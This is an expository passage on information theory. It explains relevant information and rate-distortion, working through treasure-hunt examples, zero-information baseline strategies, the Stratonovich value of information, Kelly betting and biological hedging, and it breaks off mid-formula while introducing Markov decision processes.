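Blahut and Arimoto were working on rate-distortion theory, which Shannon set out in full in 1959. A source produces a symbol X, and a receiver ends up with an imperfect copy, X̂. A distortion d(x,x̂) states how bad it is to receive x̂ when the source produced x. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information between symbol and copy that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

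R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all rules p(x̂|x) with average distortion at most D.

This becomes the definition of RI(u) when the state replaces the symbol, the action replaces the copy, and negative payoff replaces distortion. The action doesn't have to resemble the state as a copy resembles an original, because the calculation only requires a payoff for each pair of state and action.

Distortions are normally zero or more, but a payoff with its sign flipped can be negative. Regret, the best payoff available in a state minus the payoff the agent gets, is never negative and can be used instead. An exercise in Cover and Thomas, based on a result by Pinkston, shows that subtracting a fixed amount from every distortion in a state only shifts the rate-distortion curve sideways.

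*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) uses regret in this way for a system that must act on a belief, verify it or abstain. In one example, two beliefs both have 90% confidence, but one has a clean source and the other a fragile one. Acting has a payoff of 0.50 for the clean belief and −0.10 for the fragile one. For either belief, verifying has a payoff of 0.35 and abstaining has a payoff of 0. The regrets of acting, verifying and abstaining are therefore 0, 0.15 and 0.50 for the clean belief, and 0.45, 0 and 0.35 for the fragile one. If the two beliefs are equally likely, the highest possible average payoff is 0.425, so requiring an average payoff of at least 0.35 is the same as allowing an average regret of at most 0.075.

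When the allowed regret is zero and each state has a single best action, the state determines the agent's action, so H(A|S) is zero and the relevant information is the entropy of the best action, which is 1 bit in Walsh's example. Walsh groups states that share a best action and breaks ties by a fixed rule, which can preserve more information than necessary. In the two-state example, a rule that prefers action 2 whenever it ties would preserve 1 bit, although the task requires none.

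The link to compression also gives the minimum a practical meaning. By Shannon's theorem, R(D) is the number of bits per symbol needed to describe a long sequence of symbols in a single message. Suppose an informant knows where the treasure will be in 1,000 ten-box hunts and can send the agent one message beforehand. The two have agreed on 2⁷⁰ lists, each naming one random box per hunt. A typical list is right about 100 times, but roughly one in 2⁶⁸ is right 200 times or more. The informant will therefore almost always find such a list, and can identify it in 70 bits. That is 0.07 bit per hunt for a hit rate of 20%, close to the minimum of 0.064, and longer sequences would bring it closer. Telling the agent which half of the boxes contains the treasure in each hunt would give the same hit rate but take 1,000 bits.

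An informant who has to report each location separately can't use such lists, and short messages generally need more bits than the minimum. Krishnamachari gives an example in which a one-bit message describes two random binary digits. The best scheme uses half a bit per digit and gets 25% of the digits wrong on average. For long sequences, 0.189 bit per digit is enough for the same error rate. RI(u) is therefore a lower limit that an actual message about a single decision may not be able to reach.

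### The ten-box formula

The ten-box task can be solved exactly without iteration. Suppose a strategy has a hit rate of u, and we renumber the boxes, changing the treasure's location and the agent's choice in the same way. Because all the boxes are equally likely to hold the treasure, the renumbered strategy has the same hit rate and its actions carry the same amount of information. If the agent instead picks one of the 3,628,800 possible renumberings at random before each decision, its hit rate is still u, and by convexity its actions carry no more information than before.

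This blended strategy treats all boxes alike. Wherever the treasure is, the agent finds it with probability u and opens each of the nine empty boxes with probability (1 − u)/9. Since blending never increases the information, no strategy with this hit rate can do better than one that spreads its misses evenly. Overall the agent opens each box a tenth of the time, so H(A) is log₂ 10. Subtracting H(A|S) gives

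RI(u) = log₂ 10 + u log₂ u + (1 − u) log₂[(1 − u)/9], for u between 0.1 and 1.

The exponential solution gives the same strategy. When p(a) is 1/10 for every box, the probability of a hit is e^β/(e^β + 9), so a hit rate of u corresponds to β = ln[9u/(1 − u)].

| Average payoff, u | β, nats per unit of payoff | RI(u), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.74 |
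| 0.9 | 4.39 | 2.54 |
| 0.99 | 6.79 | 3.21 |
| 1 | Infinite | 3.32 |

Beta measures how much more information a small increase in payoff requires. At a hit rate of 50%, it is 2.20 nats, or 3.17 bits, per unit of payoff, so raising the hit rate by one percentage point takes about 0.032 bit more.

Georgia Tech's *Information Theory Final Exam* (2016) sets this derivation as a problem for any number of equally likely symbols, using the error rate instead of the hit rate. Students must also show where the formula stops being valid. For ten boxes, this happens at a hit rate of 0.1, where the curve and its slope both reach zero. Below that, the formula would rise again, reaching 0.152 bit at a hit rate of 0, which is the least information an agent needs to be sure of never finding the treasure. But RI(0) is zero, because it only requires a payoff of at least 0, which a random guesser also achieves.

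The exponential solution also shows how the agent that guesses within the correct half, with about 16 times the minimum information, differs from the best strategy. If two actions have the same payoff in some state, their probabilities in that state must be in the same ratio as their overall frequencies. This agent opens every box equally often overall, and every empty box has a payoff of 0, so it should open all nine empty boxes with equal probability wherever the treasure is. Instead it opens each empty box in the correct half with probability 0.2 and never opens one in the other half, which no value of β can produce. The best strategy whose actions carry 1 bit of information would find the treasure about 58% of the time.

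### Why the required payoff must be adjustable

In the quiz show example from Polani and colleagues, 100,000 units are behind the better door, and behind the worse door there is nothing in one version and 99,999 units in the other. Earning the maximum requires 1 bit of information in both versions, but the requirements differ if the agent may earn slightly less.

Let h be the probability of choosing the better door. The same symmetry argument, with two doors in place of ten boxes, gives a minimum of 1 + h log₂ h + (1 − h) log₂(1 − h) bits when h is at least one half. The average payoff is 100,000h if the worse door hides nothing, and 99,999 + h if it hides 99,999 units.

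| Required average payoff | RI if the worse door hides nothing, bits | RI if the worse door hides 99,999, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99,999.9 | 0.99998 | 0.53 |
| 99,999.5 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the other door is empty, accepting an average payoff half a unit below the maximum reduces the information the agent needs by about one ten-thousandth of a bit. If there are 99,999 units behind it, accepting the same loss reduces the information needed by the whole bit, because an agent that ignores the state already averages 99,999.5 units.

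Setting β instead of u separates the two versions in the same way. Suppose β is 0.001 nat per unit of payoff. If the worse door hides nothing, the odds that the agent chooses the better door are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, so it is almost never wrong. If the worse door hides 99,999 units, the odds are e^0.001 to 1, and the agent chooses the better door 50.02% of the time.

The mathematics doesn't determine the right value of u or β. Polani and colleagues suggest that for organisms the choice may depend on which resource is scarcer, since living things often work close to the limits of how much information they can process. An animal near its limit might do well to give up the last unit of payoff and use the bit it requires for something else.

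## Why does a baseline strategy need no information?

In the quiz show where the worse door hides 99,999 units, a contestant who opens the same door every time averages 99,999.5. This strategy is blind, meaning that its action, whether fixed or random, doesn't depend on the state. The highest average payoff of any blind strategy is the baseline payoff, u₀. Relevant information is zero for average payoffs up to u₀ and positive above it.

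### The zero point

Blind strategies are the only ones with zero mutual information. Mutual information is the average of log₂[p(a|s)/p(a)] over all states and actions. For a blind agent, the probability of each action is the same in every state, so each ratio is 1 and each logarithm is zero. To prove the converse, we can use the inverted ratio, x = p(a)/p(a|s), whose average is at most 1. Because ln x is less than x − 1 for every positive x except 1, the average of ln x is at most zero, and it equals zero only if every ratio is 1. So if an agent's choice probabilities differ even slightly between two states that can occur, its actions carry some information.

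The second step finds the best payoff available to a blind agent. Since p(a|s) is just p(a), its average payoff is

Σ p(a) E[U(a,S)], where E[U(a,S)] = Σ p(s) U(a,s).

E[U(a,S)] is what the agent would average by always taking action a. A blind strategy's payoff is a weighted average of these figures, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest of them. No blind strategy therefore beats the best fixed action:

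u₀ = max E[U(a,S)], over all actions a.

The third step applies this to RI(u). If the required payoff u is at most u₀, the best fixed action reaches it with 0 bits, so RI(u) is zero. If u is more than u₀, no blind strategy reaches it, so every strategy that reaches it has positive mutual information. RI(u) is the smallest of these values, and one of the strategies attains it, so RI(u) is positive too.

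Data compression also has a baseline that needs no information. *The Rate-Distortion Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, proves that the required rate is zero once the allowed distortion is at least that of the best constant guess. A receiver can make the same guess every time without a message. Control theory uses a similar baseline, the best result a controller can achieve without sensors.

In the ten-box task, every fixed choice of box earns 0.1. Any mixture of them also earns 0.1, so all blind strategies tie and u₀ is 0.1.

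Relevant information can be zero even when the state strongly affects the agent's payoff. Salge's *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction* (2013) describes a world with four states in which the payoff is 1 in two states and 0 in the other two, whatever the agent does. Knowing the state would let the agent predict its payoff exactly but not raise it.

### Random play and the best blind strategy

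All blind strategies tie in the ten-box task, but in other tasks the baseline can differ from what an agent earns by acting at random. In the two-box problem, the treasure is in box 1 with probability 0.7 and in box 2 with probability 0.3. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. An agent that matches the probabilities, opening box 1 in 70% of hunts, earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. An agent that always opens box 1 earns 0.7, which is the baseline.

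All three agents' actions carry 0 bits about where the treasure is. This includes the matching agent, even though over many hunts it opens each box about as often as that box holds the treasure. It opens box 1 in 70% of hunts whether or not the treasure is there, so its choice doesn't depend on where the treasure is in a given hunt. The baseline is 0.7, so an agent that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 may have learned nothing about any particular hunt.

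An agent that uses information can even do worse than the baseline. Suppose an informant names the correct box 60% of the time, wherever the treasure is. An agent that follows every tip earns 0.6, with actions that carry 0.024 bits of information about the treasure's location, while one that always opens box 1 earns 0.7. A tip for box 2 raises the probability that the treasure is there from 30% to only 39% (0.18/0.46). Box 1 is therefore the better choice whichever box the informant names, so the tips can't raise the payoff above 0.7.

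To beat the baseline, an agent must sometimes open box 2, and do so more often when the treasure is there. A result in Cover and Thomas for a source with two symbols gives the information needed for a 90% hit rate. An onlooker who knows which box the agent opened and whether it found the treasure knows where the treasure was. An onlooker who sees only the choice of box therefore can't be more uncertain about the location than about whether the agent found the treasure. At a 90% hit rate, that uncertainty is at most 0.469 bit. The uncertainty about the location was 0.881 bit before the onlooker saw the choice, so the actions must carry at least 0.881 − 0.469 = 0.41 bit of information about the location.

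An agent achieves this minimum by opening the correct box in 96% of hunts when the treasure is in box 1 and in 75% of hunts when it is in box 2. Whichever box the agent opens, the treasure is inside 90% of the time. As the required payoff drops towards 0.7, an agent following the best strategy opens box 2 less often, and at 0.7 it never opens box 2.

The gap between random play and the baseline can be much wider. Salge and Tobias Mahlmann studied a battle game in which each player commands three groups of creatures that take turns attacking an enemy group or waiting. Small neural networks played against an opponent that moved first and acted at random. A search procedure adapted the networks to win more games, use less information about the state of the battle, or do some of both.

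In one version of the game, a group strikes back only the first time an enemy attacks it in each round. A player can do well by always attacking the first enemy group, because it never wastes a turn waiting and suffers less retaliation. Once that group is dead, the game redirects the attack. Some networks won more than 70% of their games with 0 bits of information, while random play won almost none.

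A second version of the rules made the state of the battle matter. A group now struck back only if it had just waited, but it did so with three times the force. Attacks on dead groups had no effect. The best network with 0 bits won about 8% of its games, and every network that won more than half used at least 0.7 bit per decision. The search tried only some of the possible strategies, so the true minimum could be lower than 0.7 bit.

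When the baseline is already high, information may improve performance only a little. Polani and colleagues modelled a colony of cells that must grow to 100 cells before it can reproduce. At each step it stakes some cells on growth, with a 40% chance of doubling them and a 60% chance of losing them all, while some of the unstaked cells die. In a version where half of the unstaked cells die at each step, the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.28, averaged over starting sizes, and uses 4.84 bits about the colony's current size. A strategy that uses almost 0 bits still succeeds with probability 0.20.

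### Payoffs below the baseline

A blind agent can't be sure of missing the treasure in the ten-box task, because always missing it takes at least 0.152 bit of information. An agent needs only this minimum if it chooses with equal probability among the nine empty boxes. An onlooker who sees the choice can then rule out only one of the ten boxes, so the choice reveals log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 ≈ 0.152 bit about the treasure's location.

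Blind agents can miss the treasure every time in a single run. Salge notes that simulated agents that copy one another may all settle on an empty location, and would never find the treasure if it didn't move. Over many runs, however, the treasure would be in their chosen location one time in ten, so their average payoff is 0.1. To average zero, an agent would have to miss the treasure wherever it was.

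Salge and Polani bring this up because their ten-box formula gives the least information needed for a hit rate of exactly u, while their definition requires a payoff of at least u. They note that the two differ only when u is below 0.1.

In every task, earning an average payoff of exactly u takes the same minimum information as earning at least u, provided u is at or above the baseline u₀. The information-payoff curve is convex, zero up to u₀ and positive afterwards, so it keeps rising above u₀. If the strategy that earns at least u with the least information earned more than u, the higher payoff would need no more information, which is impossible on a rising curve. That strategy therefore earns exactly u. Polani and colleagues and Archer and colleagues both use the version that requires an exact payoff.

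| Average payoff | Ten boxes, at least this payoff | Ten boxes, exactly this payoff | Two boxes, at least this payoff | Two boxes, exactly this payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.152 bit | 0 bits | 0.881 bit |
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.41 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.74 bit | 0.74 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.54 bits | 2.54 bits | 0.41 bit | 0.41 bit |
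| 1 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.881 bit | 0.881 bit |

With two boxes, blind strategies can earn anything from 0.3, by always opening box 2, to 0.7, by always opening box 1. An agent therefore needs no information to earn any exact payoff in this range. Missing the treasure every time takes as much information as finding it every time, because in both cases the agent must know which box holds it.

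To measure what an agent needs, the performance requirement should be "at least" a given level. If it were "exactly" that level, an agent in the ten-box task would need more information to earn 0 than to earn 0.1, even though earning 0.1 already meets the lower standard. If the goal is to avoid the treasure, the payoff should be 1 for an empty box and 0 for the treasure. Every blind strategy then earns 0.9, and the 0.152 bit becomes the relevant information for a perfect score of 1. This is the ten-box equivalent of the task with a trap behind one of three doors.

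### Knowledge built into a strategy

An agent that always opens box 1 earns 0.7 only because the treasure is more likely to be there. One that always opens box 2 earns 0.3. Neither agent knows where the treasure is now, but the first agent's strategy reflects where the treasure tends to be. That knowledge might come from evolution, learning or a designer. For example, a cell that always makes the same amount of an enzyme can still make an amount that suits the sugar it usually encounters.

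*Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018) uses the term "no-information returns" for what an agent can obtain without information about the current state. It notes that the agent must then choose its action from the probability distribution of the states alone. The agent still relies on knowing how likely each state is and what reward each action gives.

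Relevant information doesn't count knowledge of the payoffs and the state probabilities, because its definition takes both as given. Changing what is given can change the amount of relevant information even if the agents behave the same way. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides which of two boxes will hold the treasure in 70% of hunts. An agent learns the result and always opens the favoured box. For someone who also knows the result, the agent's actions carry 0 bits about where the treasure is in any particular hunt.

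Suppose an onlooker doesn't know how the coin landed. To them, each box is equally likely to hold the treasure, but seeing the agent open box 1 raises that box's probability from 50% to 70%. The action therefore carries 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bit about the treasure's location. If we define the task from the onlooker's point of view, the baseline is 0.5 and a payoff of 0.7 requires 0.119 bit. The agent's knowledge of the coin toss counts as relevant information in this version, but it was part of the background in the other.

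Other measures count the background knowledge directly. Harwood and colleagues consider environments with n states and m actions, where an agent that follows a fixed rule has mⁿ possible policies. If we start with no idea how actions affect the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so learning the best one provides 3 bits. Two of the eight policies take the same action in every state. Learning that one of these is the best also provides 3 bits about how the environment works, even though the actions of an agent that follows it carry no information about the current state.

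Knowledge of the payoffs can be measured in a similar way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who sends an agent a message about the true reward function. If the message is always k bits long, the agent's resulting reward function can share at most k bits of mutual information with the true one. For example, if eight goals are equally likely and the agent must always get the right one, the message needs at least 3 bits.

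An agent can acquire this kind of knowledge once and use it for every later decision. A 3-bit message used for 1,000 decisions averages 0.003 bits per decision. An agent that always finds the treasure in the ten-box task needs 3.32 new bits each time, because the treasure's last location doesn't help the agent find the next one.

Saying that a baseline strategy needs "no relevant information" can therefore mislead if it suggests that an ignorant agent could do as well. In the two-box problem, an agent that doesn't know which box is favoured can guarantee an average of only 0.5, by tossing a coin. The other 0.2 comes from knowing the odds. The phrase is also a poor guide to how much a designer had to know, since one blind strategy may have far more knowledge built into it than another.

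An agent that already has a strategy suited to the task can earn the baseline payoff without sensing the current state, so it needs no information when it acts. Salge concludes that if an organism lived only in worlds where a blind strategy was best, sensing would waste resources, and an organism adapted to save them would end up with no senses.

A blind strategy may still be hard to find. In the battle game, each run of the search took 4 million games (200 generations of 20 networks, with 1,000 games per network), even though the best networks in the first version could win without observing the battle.

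## How much payoff can one more bit buy?

To see what information adds to the baseline payoff, we can read the information-payoff curve the other way. Instead of fixing a payoff and looking for the fewest bits that reach it, we fix a number of bits, I, and look for the highest payoff:

u*(I) = highest average payoff of any strategy with I(S;A) ≤ I.

*Data, Information and its Value* (Belavkin, 2024) presents the two problems as inverses of each other. With 0 bits, the highest possible payoff is the baseline, u₀. The curve rises steadily from u₀ to the maximum payoff, so each amount of information in between corresponds to exactly one payoff. For the ten-box task, we only have to solve the RI(u) formula for u.

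| Information, bits | Highest average payoff | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 3.32 | 1 | 0.03 |

### Diminishing returns

The first bit raises the payoff more than the second because the information-payoff curve is convex. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best 2-bit strategy and guessing hits about 45% of the time, and its actions carry at most 1 bit. The best 1-bit strategy must do at least as well, so the first bit provides at least half of the improvement over guessing that two bits provide. The same argument works anywhere on the curve and for any task, so an extra bit never adds more than the one before it.

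Answers to yes-or-no questions don't follow this rule. If an informant answers one question before a hunt, the agent can choose between at most two boxes, so it finds the treasure at most 20% of the time. Two answers let it choose among four boxes and succeed up to 40% of the time, and three answers let it succeed up to 80% of the time. Each answer raises the success rate by twice as much as the one before. One answer about one hunt can't give the 58% in the table, although one long message about thousands of hunts can come close.

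Ruslan Stratonovich, a Soviet physicist who developed a theory of the value of information in the 1960s, treated these two cases separately, limiting the number of different responses in one and the mutual information in the other. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, reports Stratonovich's result that the first limit never allows a higher payoff than the second for the same number of bits. The two limits become equivalent for long sequences of decisions.

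*The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2023) retells Stratonovich's example as the story of a taxi driver. A passenger appears at one of eight equally likely points on a circular road, and the driver wants to wait as near as possible. With no information, the average distance is 2 steps wherever the taxi waits. Knowing which half of the circle the passenger will be in (1 bit) reduces the average to 1 step, knowing the quarter (2 bits) reduces it to 0.5, and knowing the exact point (3 bits) reduces it to 0. The best strategies with 1 and 2 bits of mutual information achieve lower averages, about 0.64 and 0.21 steps. They usually put the taxi at the right point but occasionally send it far away, whereas a driver who knows the half is never more than 2 steps off.

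### The first fraction of a bit

In the ten-box task, the first thousandth of a bit raises the best hit rate from 10% to 11.1%. At that rate, a whole bit would add 11 hits per hunt, which is impossible, so the returns must fall quickly. For the first millionth of a bit, the rate is even higher, about 350 hits per bit, and it grows without limit as the amount of information shrinks.

Working out the information for a hit rate of 11% shows why. Mutual information is the average of log₂[p(a|s)/p(a)]. When the agent hits, the ratio is 0.11/0.10, which adds 0.0151 bit to the average. When it misses, the ratio is 0.89/0.90, which subtracts 0.0143 bit. The two nearly cancel, leaving 0.0008 bit. For a hit rate of 12%, the remainder is 0.0030 bit, so doubling the gain takes about four times the information. Close to the baseline, RI(u) is roughly 8(u − 0.1)² bits.

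The same thing happens whenever two different actions tie as the best blind action. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them earns the baseline. If it shifts the odds slightly, say to 51 to 49, towards whichever action is better in the current state, the gain in payoff is proportional to the shift, while the information grows with the square of the shift. The two actions must pay differently in at least some states, because otherwise choosing between them gains nothing.

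The start of the curve looks quite different when one blind action is strictly best. In the two-box problem, where the treasure is in box 1 with probability 0.7, opening box 2 is the better choice only when the treasure is more likely than not to be there, so slight hints don't increase the payoff.

Near the baseline, an agent following the best strategy rarely opens box 2, but when it does, the treasure is there about 70% of the time. Each such choice reveals 0.49 bit, because it raises the probability of treasure in box 2 from 30% to 70%. The choice also raises the agent's chance of a hit from 30% to 70%, a gain of 0.4, so the agent needs 0.49/0.4, or 1.22 bits per extra hit. Making such choices half as often halves both the information and the gain, so the slope stays at 1.22 down to the baseline.

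| Information, bits | Ten boxes | Two boxes, 50:50 | Two boxes, 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.519 | 0.701 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 0.559 | 0.708 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.684 | 0.768 |

An agent should use information only if β, its exchange rate between information and payoff, exceeds the slope at the baseline. In the ten-box task this slope is zero, so an agent with a β of 0.1 nat should respond slightly to the treasure's location, finding it 10.9% of the time. In the 70:30 problem, an agent with the same β should ignore the location and always open box 1.

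Belavkin's slides give the threshold for tasks like this one, with two states and a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If one state has probability p, the threshold is |ln[p/(1 − p)]|. This is 0.85 nat (1.22 bits) when p is 0.7, and zero when the two states are equally likely. Below the threshold, the equations for the best strategy have no valid solution. With a β of ln 2 (0.69), for example, they give a probability of −10% for opening box 2, and the best the agent can do is never open it.

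### The amount of information and its value

Howard's value of information for a given observation is the highest average payoff an agent can earn with that observation minus the highest it can earn without it.

*The fitness value of information* (Lachmann, Donaldson-Matasci and Bergstrom, 2009) shows that a cue's value can diverge from the number of bits it carries. In its example, an annual organism can develop into one of two forms. The first has a fitness of 5 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the second has a fitness of 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year. A cue perfectly reveals the coming year's weather. If half of all years are wet, the cue carries 1 bit and raises average fitness by 1, from 3 to 4. If a third are wet, the cue carries only 0.92 bit but raises average fitness by 1.33, because an organism without it does equally badly with either form.

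Stratonovich's value, from 1965, applies to an amount of information instead of a given observation:

V(I) = u*(I) − u₀.

The value of information, V(I), is the greatest gain in payoff that any strategy can achieve with I bits of mutual information, so it equals the inverse of RI(u) minus the baseline payoff. If the treasure in the ten-box task is worth £1,000, 1 bit is worth about £480. *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (Kamatsuka, 2022) computes V(I) by alternating between two easier problems, much as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does.

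Howard's value of an observation can't exceed Stratonovich's value of the bits it carries, because an agent's actions can't carry more information about the state than its observations do. But Howard's value can be much lower. In the 70:30 problem, the tips that are right 60% of the time carry 0.024 bit, yet their Howard value is zero. Stratonovich's value of 0.024 bit is 0.019. An agent could gain that much from a different informant, which names box 2 in 4% of hunts, is right 72% of the time when it does, and stays silent in the other 96%.

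This difference helps explain a disagreement about diminishing returns. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the value of information can show increasing returns. An informant in the 70:30 problem is an example. Tips with an accuracy of up to 70% don't raise the payoff above 0.7, even though they carry 0.1 bit at 70%. At 80%, they carry 0.24 bit and raise the payoff to 0.8. Stratonovich's value has no such flat stretch because it allows a different informant for each amount of information. The best informant carrying 0.1 bit would raise the payoff to 0.77.

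Behringer and Belavkin (2025), in *The Value of Information in Economic Contexts*, attribute the disagreement to costs, which Radner and Stiglitz deducted from the payoff. But the tips in this example are free and still show increasing returns, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Behringer and Belavkin prefer to keep value and cost separate, unlike economists who study rational inattention, who include the cost of information in the agent's problem. When the two are separate, V(I) is the most an agent should pay for I bits.

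*Value of information in the binary case and confusion matrix* (Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe, 2022) uses V(I) to set an upper limit on the accuracy of financial forecasts, against which forecasters can compare their own results. Suppose a price is equally likely to rise or fall tomorrow, and past prices carry 0.1 bit of information about the direction. No forecast based on those prices alone can be right more than 68% of the time. An accuracy of 53%, which might sound respectable for a market forecast, requires only 0.0026 bit.

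### Kelly's gambler

In the tasks so far, the value of a bit depends on the payoffs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a case where a bit always has the same value. A gambler bets at even money on baseball games between evenly matched teams and receives the results over a private wire before the bookmaker does. If the wire is perfect, the gambler stakes everything on each game and doubles the money.

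Now suppose the wire is wrong 10% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, because the average grows by a factor of 1.8 per game. But a single error loses it all, and the chance of surviving even ten games is only 35%. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate, the average of log₂ of the factor by which the money changes. This measures growth in doublings per game. The best stake is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, or 80% of the money. Each win multiplies the money by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2, so the growth rate is

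0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 doublings per game.

The wire also carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit about each result, and the two figures are equal for any error rate. In this game the information-payoff curve is a straight line, and each bit adds one doubling.

The reason is that a gambler can divide the stake. Take a race with ten equally likely horses and a bookmaker who pays ten times the stake on the winner. If a tip identifies the half of the field that contains the winner, the gambler puts a fifth of the money on each of those five horses and doubles the money every time. If a tip instead picks out one horse and is right 58% of the time, the gambler puts 58% on that horse and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Each race then multiplies the money by 5.8 or 0.47, which also averages one doubling per race. Both tips carry 1 bit and are worth the same to the gambler. In the ten-box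 task, however, the agent can open only one box, so the first tip gives a hit rate of 20% and the second a hit rate of 58%.

Kelly showed that if the bookmaker sets unfair odds by misjudging the horses but takes no cut, a tip still adds its full number of bits to the growth rate, and the gambler can grow richer even without one. This simple rule fails if the track takes a percentage of each bet or if the gambler can't reinvest winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, so for ten equally likely horses the curve has the same shape as in the ten-box task.

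### The fitness value of information

Living things do reinvest, since offspring produce more offspring. An earlier paper by Bergstrom and Lachmann, also titled *The fitness value of information*, applies Kelly's argument to a lineage whose members all face the same weather each year. If every member develops the same form and that form dies in the wrong weather, one bad year ends the lineage. Natural selection therefore favours lineages that hedge by having some members develop each form. When the wrong form is always fatal, the best proportions match the probabilities of the two kinds of year, and a cue raises the long-run growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the cue and the weather.

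Lachmann and colleagues give an example with ten equally likely environments, in each of which only one form survives. Without a cue, a tenth of the population survives each year. A cue that narrows the possibilities to five lets a fifth survive, so 1 bit doubles the number of survivors.

When the wrong form is merely less fit, the gain in growth rate is at most the mutual information. In the wet and dry example, the lineage should hedge only if the probability of a wet year is between 1/7 and 5/7. Outside that range, all members should develop the same form.

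| Probability of a wet year | Cue | Information, bits | Gain in growth rate, doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Right 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | Always right | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | Right 60% of the time | 0.01 | 0 |

After the first cue, the probability of a wet year is 0.7 or 0.3. The lineage still hedges in both cases, so it gains the full mutual information. After the perfect cue it stops hedging. It would do better with more specialised forms than the two available, and it gains only 0.65 doublings from 1 bit. In the last row, the cue adds nothing because the probability of a wet year stays above 5/7 whatever the cue indicates, and every member develops the wet form anyway.

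The limit depends on all members receiving the same cue. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that a population can exceed it when each member senses the environment separately. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, the wrong form is fatal, and each member's own sensor is right 90% of the time. Each sensor carries 0.53 bit. If the members' errors are independent, about 90% of a large population survives every year, compared with 50% when members choose at random, a gain of log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 doublings per year. A shared cue with the same accuracy would add only 0.53 doublings per year, because it would mislead everyone in one year out of ten.

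### Is there a limit to what a bit can unlock?

A lineage with a shared cue gains at most one doubling per bit, which suggests that a similar limit might apply to any system that acts on what it observes. One conjecture held that observing one more bit lets a system perform at most one more bit of optimisation. In this conjecture, a system receives a random goal and tries to steer an outcome towards it. The bits of optimisation are the bits of information that the outcome provides about the goal.

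A lamp with two switches fits the conjecture. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. A coin toss sets the first switch and the agent sets the second. If the agent can't see the first switch, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the agent does, and the outcome carries no information about the goal. If the agent can see it, it can make the lamp lit or dark as the goal requires, so observing one bit allows one bit of optimisation.

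A password-protected machine is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the machine displays any message of a million binary digits, but only if the user first enters a random password of 50 binary digits. A user who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, which allows about a billionth of a bit of optimisation on average, while a user who knows it can set all million digits. Each of the 50 observed bits therefore adds about 20,000 bits of optimisation, and a machine that displays longer messages would raise that figure without limit.

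This is consistent with diminishing returns, which means that each bit is worth no more than the one before it in the same task. It doesn't limit how much the first bit is worth, because that depends on the payoffs. A safe with a 50-digit binary password is like the ten-box task with 2⁵⁰ boxes. Opening it every time takes 50 bits whether it holds £1,000 or £1 billion, so the average value of a bit is £20 in the first case and £20 million in the second.

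Returns still diminish within this task. The first bit of mutual information raises the average payoff by at most 2.3% of the safe's contents, and the last of the 50 bits adds about 1.7%. An agent could achieve the first bit's gain by learning the whole password on roughly one attempt in 50 and nothing on the others. If it instead learns the password one digit at a time, it opens the safe about once in 1,000 attempts with 40 digits and half the time with 49, so the last digit adds half the contents to its average payoff.

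If payoffs are never negative, observing k binary digits multiplies the best average payoff by at most 2ᵏ. An agent that can't see the digits can guess them and act as if the guess were correct. Some guess is right with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the agent earns at least that fraction of what it would earn by seeing them. The one-for-one limit in the conjecture does hold for the narrower aim of making an outcome more predictable, where each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

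## What changes when the agent acts many times?

In the ten-box task, opening a box doesn't affect where the next treasure will be. In many other tasks, each action helps determine the state the agent faces next. This makes it harder to work out the minimum information the agent needs for a given level of performance, because the payoff of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the strategy affects how often each state comes up.

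A tiny version of the colony game from Polani and colleagues shows both effects. In this version, a colony needs only four cells to reproduce, and unstaked cells always survive. As before, the staked cells double with probability 0.4 and otherwise die. The colony must stake at least one cell at each step, and the payoff is 1 if it reaches four cells and 0 if it dies out.

Suppose the colony has three cells and stakes one. It succeeds immediately with probability 0.4. Otherwise it has two cells left. If it then stakes both, its overall probability of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If it keeps staking one cell at a time, that probability is 0.58. The chance of success after taking a given action in a given state therefore depends on the rest of the strategy.

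The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It adds a rule p(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and a reward r for each such step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given strategy. Values and payoffs determine each other:

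U(a,s) = Σ p(s'|s,a) [r + V(s')], summed over the next states,

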